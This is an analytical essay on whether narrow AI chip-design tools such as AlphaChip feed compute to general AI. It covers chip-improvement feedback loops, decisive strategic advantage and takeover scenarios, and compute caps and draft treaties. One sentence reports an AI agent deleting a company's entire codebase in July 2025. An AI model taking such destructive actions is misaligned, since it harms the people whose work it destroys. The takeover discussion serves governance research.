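Competing labs would get the improved chips at about the same time. By November 2026, Nvidia was shipping its newest system, built around its Rubin processor, to Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, and labs can rent from any of these that has capacity. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, whose purchases had almost tripled in a year. Nvidia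 could favour some customers when chips are scarce, but it has little reason to let one lab buy everything, since it would then depend on a single customer.

Chinese developers are the main exception. Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China in its forecast for the following quarter, so a gain that spreads quickly among American labs may barely reach their Chinese rivals.

### If a software vendor owns the tool

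Companies such as Synopsys and Cadence license design software to chip companies. They have no large stock of AI chips and train no frontier models. They profit from a design gain through licence fees, and their customers keep the rest of the gain. A customer that sells chips, such as Nvidia, would then share its part with its own buyers.

The vendor earns more by selling to many chip companies, so the gain should spread further than in the other two cases. If Nvidia, AMD and the designers of Google's and Amazon's chips all license the tool, each one's chips improve and none gets much of an advantage over the others. The first customer might be ahead for one chip generation, because a rival that buys the licence later still has to design a chip with the tool and wait for it to be manufactured. If the tool learns from earlier designs, as AlphaChip does, a company with many old designs to train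 it on should also get better results than a newcomer.

This would be a difficult position for a company that made only narrow tools for safety reasons. It might refuse both to build a general model and to sell to anyone who did. But its customers would be chip designers, who would sell to cloud companies, which would rent to the labs. A licence that banned the use of the chips for general models would be hard to enforce after so many sales, and displacement would let labs benefit even if everyone obeyed it. To keep the gain away from general AI, the vendor would have to keep the tool off the market or find customers whose chips are no use to the labs.

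An AI developer could also keep the gain to itself by buying the vendor or an exclusive licence to the tool. Only that developer's chips would then improve, as if it had built the tool itself.

### More running copies

A lab can use extra compute to run more copies of a model it already has. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader whose models are no longer much better than its rivals' can still run more of them, or run them faster.

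When a lab uses extra compute for inference, the benefit is proportional to the compute. With 10 per cent more, it can run 1.1 million copies of a model instead of 1 million, whereas using the same compute for pretraining reduces the avoidable loss by only about 1.4 per cent. Inference also needs no new training, so the lab benefits as soon as the chips are running. If Jalapeño's lead per watt in OpenAI's tests also held for the company's own models, a data centre that could power 1 million copies on Nvidia's older chips could power 1.5 to 1.9 million on Jalapeño. AI tools contributed only a small part of that difference.

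The value of additional copies depends on the work. A company that searches software for security flaws can give each copy a different program to examine, so 10 per cent more copies should examine about 10 per cent more programs. Extra copies help less when the steps of a task have to be done in order, or when the copies all make the same mistake. They also can't solve a problem that the model would fail at however many times it tried. But in business or war, a side that ran far more copies of an equally good AI than its rival could have a large advantage.

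A 10 per cent difference is small compared with some existing gaps in compute between labs. On Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, yet few would say it dominated SpaceXAI. But 10 per cent is roughly the gap between the medians for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A private gain of that size could determine which of two closely matched labs has more compute, and perhaps which reaches a new capability first.

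### Could a chip lead become decisive?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is a far higher standard than having the best model or the largest market share, because the holder has to be able to overcome every rival, including governments with armies and nuclear weapons.

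Nobody knows how large a lead this would take. Bostrom compares the length of the lead with the time it takes to go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. If that takes years, a rival a few months behind will go through the same stages soon after the leader. If it takes days or weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else starts. Even a long lead is not always enough. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but did not take over the world.

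Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so a lab would need about five times as much compute as its rivals to be a year ahead, and a 10 per cent gain puts it about three weeks ahead. A chip-design tool could produce a decisive lead by itself only if it made chips several times better and its owner kept those chips from everyone else, or if the transition to superintelligence was so fast that a lead of a few weeks was enough.

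The supply chain is an obstacle to the first possibility. A lab with a vastly better design would still have to get it manufactured in large numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Jalapeño, and TSMC also makes Nvidia's processors. TSMC would have to take capacity from other customers to replace one lab's whole fleet quickly. Forethought expects power to be less concentrated when AI progress depends on better chips than when it depends on software alone, because the companies and countries that supply the chip industry gain influence. It names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Any of them could slow the leader down or demand access to what the leader makes.

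Rivals can make up for a small gain almost immediately by spending more, and they can imitate a large one within a few years. They may also steal the leader's models, which better chips don't make any harder to copy. Export controls make it harder for some countries to respond. A Chinese lab that can't buy the best chips has fewer ways to make up for an American design gain, so a gain that gave no American company a lead over the others could still increase the United States' lead over China.

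A very fast change is harder to rule out. Forethought describes a scenario in which AI automates research on AI software, and progress then accelerates on the chips that labs already have. The leader would not need new chips during those months, so factories and suppliers could do little to restrain it. Forethought thinks that power could end up with a single company. The advantage would go to whoever started with the most chips and the best algorithms. A design tool that had improved the leader's chips in earlier years would have helped, but a few per cent from better circuits would matter much less than the number of chips the company had bought and the quality of its software.

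## Does the gain feed back into still better chips?

Better chips can run better AI, which can help engineers design still better chips. This loop yields little with a narrow design tool, because the tool does only part of the work of improving chips and people do the rest at their usual speed. AI would have to take over most of that work for each round to bring a larger gain than the last, and general models are the most likely to do so. Progress in chips might then keep accelerating, though software would probably improve sooner.

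### Loops that fade and loops that accelerate

Suppose a design tool makes the next generation of chips 10 per cent faster. Running the tool on those chips lets the company try more layouts, which makes the following generation 1 per cent faster than it would otherwise have been. That 1 per cent leads to another 0.1 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to about 11 per cent, nine-tenths of which the company would have got without the feedback loop.

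In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define *r* as the number of times the output of research doubles when the total amount of research doubles. The total includes research from past years because engineers build on what others learned before them. In a feedback loop, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

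In their example, a system has received 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of the output, or 2 units, so its input grows by 1 per cent. By the time the input has reached 400 units, the system needs twice as much output just to keep growing at the same rate:

| *r* | Output at 400 units of input | Reinvested | Growth of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 2.8 | 0.7% |
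| 1 | 40 | 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 2% |

Human population grew this way for most of history. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and about 60 years to double from 1.6 billion, because more people meant more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm. Such acceleration eventually ends because *r* falls as a system approaches a physical limit.

### Forethought's estimate for chips

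For the case in which AI does all the intellectual work of the chip industry, from design to manufacturing equipment, Davidson and colleagues arrive at *r* in several steps:

| What the step takes into account | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in FLOP per dollar, compared with all inputs to hardware research | about 5 |
| Human thinking is only 60% of those inputs | about 3 |
| Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI | about 6 |
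| Researchers use up the easy improvements | about 4 |
| Experts warn that present chip technology is near its limits | lower, but well above 1 |

Only the 5 comes from a historical trend. The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the last two reductions are judgements. The increase from 3 to 6 reflects two benefits of better chips. If chips become twice as good, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and also train a better model, so each researcher gets more done. Davidson had earlier estimated that doubling training compute produces one to two doublings in what a model achieves per operation, and the note assumes one. Without this second benefit, the reduction for easy improvements would leave *r* at about 2, which is still enough for acceleration.

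From this they put the chance that the chip loop could sustain acceleration by itself at "very roughly" 65 per cent. They give about 50 per cent for software alone and about 80 per cent for a loop in which robots also build the factories. They leave regulation and other human obstacles out of these figures, and warn that their methods are rough. I would treat the 65 per cent as a reason to take the chip loop seriously, but not as a measurement.

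### Why chip research needs ever more people

Historical evidence seems to point the other way. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, report that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort as the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. This measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Other choices about which of the industry's research to count give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

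These findings are compatible with a high *r*, even though research became 18 times less productive. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21.5 times over the period, making chips about 3 million times denser. Research increased 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of research came with about 5.1 doublings of density. That is close to the figure Davidson and colleagues start from, although they measure FLOP per dollar. The 8-fold and 26-fold estimates of research growth give 7.2 and 4.6 doublings of density.

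The findings do rule out steady progress from a team of fixed size. Better chips don't create more human engineers, so the industry had to keep hiring. AI systems that do research would multiply as chips improved, and a high *r* means their numbers could grow faster than the work got harder. But this helps only if AI can do the work that the industry hired people to do.

Past growth may also be a poor guide to what happens if a company suddenly adds a million AI researchers. Many might duplicate each other's work, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes this case against the usual method of inferring *r* from historical growth rates. Bloom and colleagues also expect duplication to be a bigger problem when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually.

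### How far and how fast chips could improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude, or a million times. The estimate starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement.

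Most of this would require technology that nobody has yet developed. Forethought expects only about a 200-fold improvement from today's kind of chip. That figure comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, which uses a simple model and gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Chips that avoid erasing information might go beyond Landauer's limit. All these figures measure energy efficiency, whereas the estimate of *r* uses cost, so they don't show exactly how many doublings of FLOP per dollar remain.

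The value of *r* also does not measure delays. Even if AI could design a chip in a day, a company might still need about two years to manufacture and install it in large numbers, as OpenAI does with Jalapeño. A strong chip loop might therefore bring larger improvements with each generation, while the generations still arrived many months apart. AI that also improved manufacturing could shorten the wait, but a tool that only designs chips could not.

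### What narrowness does to the loop

Suppose a tool does 20 per cent of the work of chip research. Even if it becomes infinitely fast, the other 80 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole becomes at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times faster. By the formula used earlier for a program held back by memory, a tool that does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people speeds up the whole by

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

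| Share of the work the tool does | Tool 10 times as fast | Tool 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.247 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Narrowness matters most in the second round of the loop. Suppose the tool is already 10 times as fast as people, and chips then become 10 times better, making it 100 times as fast. Chip research speeds up by only a further 2 per cent if the tool does 20 per cent of the work, compared with 74 per cent if it does 90 per cent.

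The limit of 1.25 assumes that engineers can't make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones. In practice they might be able to, for example by testing thousands of layouts instead of thinking hard about one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the limit that allows for this:

(1 − *p*)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. For a 20 per cent share, the formula gives a limit of 1.25 if σ is 0, and about 1.8 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research. Nobody has measured σ for chip research, so 1.25 may be too low, but there is still a limit if σ is below 1.

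If a tool made all chip research 25 per cent faster, firms kept expanding their research at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, and *r* stayed near 5, chips would be about 40 per cent better after five years than without the tool. Over decades, the advantage would grow to about threefold and then level off. But a layout program does far less than 20 per cent of chip research as Davidson and colleagues define it, because it can't do most of the work on factories and materials.

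Tadepalli distinguishes an AI's capability as a researcher, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, which is how much it gets done per unit of compute. In his model of AI research, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. The same reasoning applies to chip research. Better chips let a narrow tool do more work on its own task, but they don't increase the share of tasks it can do.

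*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes what happens when AI speeds up only one part of a process. Progress may accelerate for a while, in what the paper calls a growth spurt, until the parts that AI can't improve limit the overall pace. The part that AI improves may also be close to its limit. For example, a kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

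General models can take over more of the tasks as they improve. Tadepalli estimates how quickly this is happening in AI research from the length of tasks that models complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates that the returns to capability are 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), and like *r* they need to exceed 1. The returns to efficiency are only 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. He finds that slow growth in efficiency is the likelier obstacle, though for a narrow tool the obstacle would be capability.

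A developer could also try to automate chip research with many narrow tools, each doing a few per cent of the work. If together they covered nearly all of it, the limit on any one tool would no longer hold back the feedback loop. This would resemble the collection of tools Drexler described, in which the general ability belongs to the whole system. But someone would still have to choose the problems and combine the tools' results, and if people kept doing that, their speed would limit the loop.

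A small amount of automation outside software could matter much more once general models do the software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, but the result suggests that a narrow tool's modest contribution could strengthen a feedback loop that general models had already started.

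### Why software may improve first

The software loop can run on existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers it possible that the first AI able to fully automate AI development would create dramatically more advanced systems within months. The chip loop would then matter mainly if software progress stalled, or later, once new chips and the factories to make them were ready.

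However, software's returns look weaker than those for chips. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that the software loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived, though the figure has been rising.

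Software research may also run short of compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. To find out whether more thinking can replace experiments, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how readily firms use more of one when the other becomes more expensive. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and adding many AI researchers could sustain progress with the same chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually limits what the researchers can do. An intelligence explosion would in that case require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a fixed team of humans would make progress at an accelerating rate, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

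They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per firm per year and 27 in all. They compared changes in each firm's research compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. They did this in two ways, once counting compute in operations and once counting how many experiments the size of a leading model it could pay for:

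| Data or method | Elasticity, counting operations | Elasticity, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so they read the −0.10 as approximately zero, meaning that labour can't replace large experiments at all. The two approaches give different results because computing operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while leading models grew so fast that an experiment of their size became more expensive.

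The data can't show which approach is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each firm used for research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed, which seriously weakens the estimates near zero. The estimates above 1 are fragile too, since calculating compute prices differently lowers the main one to 0.89. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

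The value of better chips depends heavily on whether research labour can replace experiments. Suppose a lab can run 100 large experiments a year and AI gives it ten times as much research labour. If labour can't replace experiments, the lab is still limited to what it can learn from 100 of them, and chips that are 10 per cent faster let it run 110. If labour can replace them, the lab can make rapid progress without the faster chips.

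## What does keeping the design tool narrow still protect against?

Keeping the design tool narrow still protects people from the tool itself, because it can only design chips, however fast those chips become. Narrowness protects less against the tool's owner and against general AI, because both can benefit from the extra compute. Most of that protection remains while gains are as small as today's, but a tool that made chips several times better would remove much of it.

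Someone who wants AI to stay narrow may be hoping for any of these protections:

- The tool cannot act outside its own domain.
- The tool's owner gains no power outside that domain.
- The world's most capable general AI grows no stronger.

Keeping a chip-design tool narrow provides only some of the protections that narrowness provides in a chess program.

### What the tool itself can do

AlphaChip takes a list of circuit blocks and returns a position for each one. On chips ten times as fast, it could try more layouts in an hour, but it still couldn't read or send email. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives two reasons for expecting such limits to hold. First, a system cannot use information it never received, so a program that had learned physics without any language could not work out the text of a Wikipedia article. Second, abilities that a task doesn't need take up memory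 and computing time, so developers who want a fast, cheap system have a reason to leave them out. Drexler compares this to a race car, which is built for speed and can't carry a load of passengers.

Developers have been less keen to leave abilities out than this suggests. Drexler revisited his report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Companies can easily adapt such a model to one job, but the model may keep many of its other abilities.

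A chip-design tool made by restricting a more general model is only as narrow as those restrictions. One method, machine unlearning, suppresses a model's abilities in a dangerous field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that unlearning can make models safer but sacrifices some useful abilities, and that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive. A layout program that never learned any virology doesn't need unlearning in that field, and it doesn't need access to other systems. The same report mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, which a program that only outputs the positions of circuit blocks could not do.

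A narrow design tool can still make mistakes within its own domain. If it leaves a security flaw in a circuit and verification misses it, the flaw could end up in millions of chips.

It may also be hard to get large compute gains from a tool that stays narrow. AlphaChip only arranges finished blocks, and its gains are small. OpenAI credits Jalapeño's much larger gains to designing hardware and software together, and a tool that did both would have to cover language models as well as circuits. Aguirre warns that trying hard to increase any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence tends to increase the others. Drexler would probably answer that several specialised tools could share the work, since even the methods for designing circuits and aircraft structures differ. But a single tool that did all of it might be too broad to offer much reassurance.

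### What the owner gains

Profits from any tool are useful in every domain. A company that used a protein tool to discover medicines could spend its profits on lobbying or on training a chatbot. So keeping a tool narrow never confined its owner's power to the tool's domain.

A chip-design tool can also bring its owner compute, even if the tool only designs chips. An AI developer that owns such a tool can use the compute to run more copies of its general model, and those copies can write software or talk to voters.

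How much power this gives the owner depends on what others have. Drexler warns against confusing an ability that is enormous by present standards with a strategic advantage, which also requires that rivals lack that ability. Even if every AI developer uses the same design tool and none gets ahead, they may all gain power over those without a large stock of compute, including most governments.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that widely sharing an AI system with no direct harmful use can still be dangerous if the system helps with AI research, because more actors can then develop frontier AI and a coordinated pause becomes harder. A chip-design tool could have this effect even if it did nothing to improve the leading chips. A government without an experienced design team might use one to produce a competitive AI chip, though it would still need a factory. If foreign suppliers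 refused to sell it their best chips, a better design for an older factory could make up part of the difference.

### How much stronger general AI becomes

Keeping the design tool narrow can't completely prevent general AI from getting stronger, because any extra compute that reaches general AI strengthens it a little. The table uses the earlier assumption that training compute grows fivefold a year. Its last two columns are alternatives because the owner can spend the extra compute on running more copies or on training.

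| Compute for general models | What the tool can do | If spent on copies | If spent on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% more | design chips | 0.8% more copies | general AI advances 2 days sooner |
| 10% more | design chips | 10% more copies | 3 weeks sooner |
| 5 times as much | design chips | 5 times as many copies | 1 year sooner |

The incomplete protection hardly matters if a tool brings general AI two days closer, but a year could matter a great deal to a government that was counting on that time to write safety rules. The second column stays the same throughout, so someone who looks only at the tool could miss the change.

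### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler describes a future of many separate AI services, each performing a bounded task with limited time, resources and scope. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of the world than any person has and still only translate text. Acquiring money or resisting shutdown would not help it do that. Drexler concludes that people can have superhuman AI without building a single agent that pursues open-ended goals.

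Drexler thinks keeping AI tools narrow makes rapid progress safer but doesn't limit how far it goes. The services he describes include AI research, and he lists chip design among its tasks, along with developing training algorithms and benchmarks. None of these tasks needs a system that can do everything. As tools take over more of them, AI improves faster and faster without any machine rewriting itself.

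He also accepts that advanced services would make dangerous general agents easier to build, and thinks people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it. He proposes preparing for this by using advanced AI to design security measures and test them against simulated attacks. In his later review, he still sees little need for general agents, but finds that language models have made them look easier to build than he had thought. This makes fungible compute more concerning, because the owners of better chips could use them to run such agents as well as bounded services.

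Drexler does discuss one shared input, hardware. If chips are already plentiful when someone invents much better AI software, which is called a hardware overhang, the new software could do far more work at once than if chips were scarce. He thought an overhang probably already existed for human-level AI. In 2017 a $150,000 machine could perform about 10^15 operations per second, and recognising images about as well as a person does took a hundred-thousandth of that capacity. Drexler guessed that the same work would occupy about a thousandth of a human brain, which implies that the machine had about 100 times the brain's raw capacity.

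The estimate depends heavily on that guess. If it is roughly right, keeping AI out of chip design would not have prevented human-level AI, because the hardware was already good enough. Better chips would still let people run more copies once the software existed.

### Aguirre's case for tool AI

Aguirre argues that people can get nearly everything they want from AI without building AGI. For example, they can make progress in nuclear physics by giving existing physicists better tools. Curing diseases would take longer this way, which he admits is a real drawback. He also thinks developers can combine several tools, none of them close to AGI, into a powerful system, as long as people can follow what the system does and make its important decisions.

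Narrow tools have predictable scope, and Aguirre wants the law to reward this. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes the strictest liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer whose system was narrow, weak or passive could ask for ordinary liability, which requires proof that the developer was at fault.

He relies on legal caps on compute to keep general AI from growing too strong, and he expects cheaper and more efficient chips to make those caps harder to maintain. He also expects the AI industry to keep buying huge amounts of specialised hardware for smaller models. A chip-design tool would therefore have plenty of customers in the world he proposes, but it would also weaken the caps, which are one of his main safeguards. He welcomes tools that speed up other technologies, which include AI chips.

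Drexler expects general capabilities to grow and wants defences ready for them, while Aguirre wants governments to limit them. Neither relies on narrowness alone to keep general AI weak, so the argument from fungible compute is a stronger objection to a simpler plan, where developers build only narrow tools and hope that is enough.

### Does the argument prove too much?

General AI also depends on power stations, banks and human chip engineers. If a chip-design tool is dangerous because it supplies general AI, then so are a wind farm that powers a data centre and the bank that financed the wind farm. Few people would accept that, so a critic could say that the argument must contain a mistake.

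The argument concludes only that a narrow tool can have effects outside its domain. That is just as true of a wind farm, and isn't by itself a reason to oppose either one. The difference is that some people propose narrow tools, but not wind farms, as a way to keep AI safe. The wind farm comparison is still a valid objection to banning chip-design tools merely because some of the gain reaches general AI. To justify treating the tool differently from a wind farm, supporters of a ban would have to show that its contribution is unusually large, fast or exclusive.

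The tool's contribution is not unusually large at present. In the earlier example, a redesigned block gave a data centre about 0.8 per cent more compute. If the site used 1,000 megawatts, it could get the same increase from about 8 megawatts of extra electricity, which a small gas turbine could supply. Investment contributes even more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. An investor could match the tool's gain by adding about 0.8 billion dollars to every 100 billion.

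Any number of sites can use the same chip design, whereas a turbine serves only one. If fifty such data centres installed the new chip, the redesign would be worth about 400 megawatts, as much as fifty small turbines. The value of a design tool therefore grows with the number of chips in the world, even if the tool gets no better.

Speed matters because people need time to respond. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on tracking how far AI takes over AI research, points out that institutions may not move faster when AI does. Rapid progress could also push decision-makers into hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. A tool that fitted five years of chip progress into one would make both problems much worse. Today's tools save a few months at best, and a company could probably install a gas turbine for power before chips designed with them arrived in large numbers.

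A company can keep a design tool to itself, which gives more reason to treat it differently from other inputs. Rivals can usually buy electricity and borrow money from the same suppliers, and engineers who change jobs take their skills with them. Drexler thinks that private, rapidly improving tools for AI research could open wide gaps between competitors. A chip-design tool would have to produce a much larger gain than any so far to have that effect.

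### What human engineers would have done anyway

A design tool's contribution is the difference between the chip engineers make with it and the chip they would have made without it in the same time and with the same money. Chip performance per dollar has recently risen by 49 per cent a year, which is a factor of 2.22 over two years. If a tool makes one generation a further 3 per cent better, the factor becomes 2.29. Nearly all of that improvement would have happened without the tool, though an announcement might credit all of it to AI.

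Human engineers have done far more to supply general AI with compute than any design tool has. Anyone who objects to AlphaChip on those grounds should object more strongly to the engineers who design Nvidia's chips and the factories that make them.

The comparison can also reveal effects that the tool's own output doesn't show. If AlphaChip saves several weeks of floorplanning, the engineers who did that work can spend the time on the chip's architecture, where larger gains are possible. This is displacement again, with people instead of chips. But the company might instead employ fewer engineers and keep the savings, in which case the chip would be no better.

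So the objection is largely right about present tools, which contribute about as much as an extra team of good engineers. It would be wrong about a tool that did ten years of human engineers' work in one year, especially if only one company had it.

### Why the domain matters

Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that GPT-4 did, or about 2 × 10^20 operations given his figure of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. A narrow tool can therefore use very little compute, and a chip-layout program may too. But chip companies use layouts to make the hardware that language models run on, whereas biologists use protein structures to study diseases and develop drugs, which hardly helps anyone train a language model.

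The table gives rough judgements for several kinds of narrow tool. The third column leaves out money, which any profitable tool can provide.

| Narrow tool | What it improves | Effect on general AI | Danger in its own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | chess | almost none | almost none |
| Protein-structure predictor | biology and medicine | slight | some, if misused |
| Virology expert | research on viruses | slight | severe, if misused |
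| Chip-layout program | new AI chips | direct, after a few years | low |
| Program that speeds up AI kernels | chips already in use | direct, within weeks | low |

A program that only speeds up kernels is at least as narrow as one that lays out chips, but it would help general AI much sooner because nobody has to manufacture anything. AlphaEvolve, which runs on general models, has already sped up kernels for Gemini, and a narrow program could in principle do the same.

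Narrowness is an equally poor guide to how much harm people could do with a tool. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules than its general abilities call for, even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own. A tool's domain matters more than its narrowness to someone worried that general AI will arrive too soon or that people will misuse AI. Narrowness matters more to someone worried about what an AI system might do by itself.

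### Choosing which tools to build first

A principle in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could help with choosing between domains. *Differential technology development*, an online guide, quotes his view that it matters whether a technology is developed, and also when, by whom and in what context. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues explain in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* that people typically use the idea to argue for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

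Their 2022 working paper, also called *Differential technology development*, concentrates on how technologies affect one another. Their model case is low-emission energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink et al (2024) recommend the same approach for AI and synthetic biology. They suggest it may help to delay risk-increasing technologies and favour those that defend against a dangerous technology, make it safer or replace it.

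In some domains, narrow AI is a safer replacement for general AI. A biologist who has AlphaFold doesn't need a general model to predict a protein's structure. A chip-design tool can also replace a general model for chip design, but the better chips it helps produce make general models cheaper to run for every other task. Two products are complements when a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as with petrol and cars. Better chips and general AI are complements, so a chip-design tool may reduce the use of general AI in chip design while increasing it everywhere else.

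Better chips also help people who work on safety and defence, so a design tool doesn't only add to the risk. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI would speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. An AI system can try thousands of versions of a program overnight if a test shows which one runs fastest, but no comparable test shows which version of a model is safe. If this is right, giving both kinds of research the same amount of extra compute would help capabilities more. If defensive work sped up more instead, extra compute could reduce the overall risk.

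According to Sandbrink et al., the approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, which they think is sometimes possible. The effects of a tool that designs AI chips are easy to foresee, but in 2005 it would have been very hard to foresee the effects of a tool that improved graphics chips.

Timing is harder to influence in chip design, because chip companies have strong commercial reasons to build the tools themselves. A public funder that refused to support a chip-design tool would probably delay it very little. The funder might achieve more by spending the money on protein research or software security, if companies are investing less there. A developer that builds only narrow tools for safety reasons could likewise leave chip design and AI kernels to others.

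## Could limits on compute block the route from chip tools to general AI?

Governments could block the route from chip tools to general AI, but only with limits far stricter than any now in force. A low cap on training compute would stop developers from using better chips to train larger general models, as long as inspectors knew where the chips were and counted their total performance rather than their number. A rule against AI that improves AI would probably either miss chip design or forbid far too much. Restricting new chips to inference would limit training only after a lab's older chips, which can do both, wore out.

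### Bans on AI that improves AI

In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the plan's main parts as licensing based on compute, bans on dangerous abilities such as self-improvement, and a requirement that developers justify the safety of their systems. One of the plan's conditions is that no AI may improve another AI.

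This condition may not cover chip design. AlphaChip lays out circuits and doesn't change any AI system. On a narrow reading, the condition forbids things like using one model to write another's training code, and doesn't restrict chip companies. A broader reading would cover anything that gives AI more compute. But that would include AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, and perhaps software that helps a power company run its grid.

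ControlAI narrowed the condition to "found systems", which are programs that a computer arrives at by mathematical optimisation rather than ones people write. This exempts most ordinary software, but not ChatGPT or nearly any other useful AI. Oddly, the definition covers AlphaChip, whose parameters were set by training, but not simulated annealing, a procedure that people wrote. A company could therefore go on using simulated annealing to place the same blocks on the same chip, a task at which it generally outperformed AlphaChip in tests by Cheng and colleagues.

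When the plan came out, one critic suspected that the condition would be too unpopular to implement or, in a milder form, too weak to be useful. This objection applies well to chip design, because the broad version would take useful tools away from Google, OpenAI and AMD, and the narrow version would leave the route open. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that more than 20 British parliamentarians backed its campaign in under three months. But they backed binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, and such rules are easier to defend in public than a ban on layout software.

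Another version would let AI improve AI if humans approve. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a red line of this kind in 2024. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the product of a workshop with 20 experts, notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Engineers verify each chip design and managers decide whether to pay for manufacturing it, so chip projects would meet almost any criteria, and the red line would not have stopped AlphaChip or Jalapeño.

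### A ban on better chip designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence. Article VIII restricts research on algorithms for general AI, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The restriction on chip design applies equally to Nvidia's engineers and to tools such as AlphaChip.

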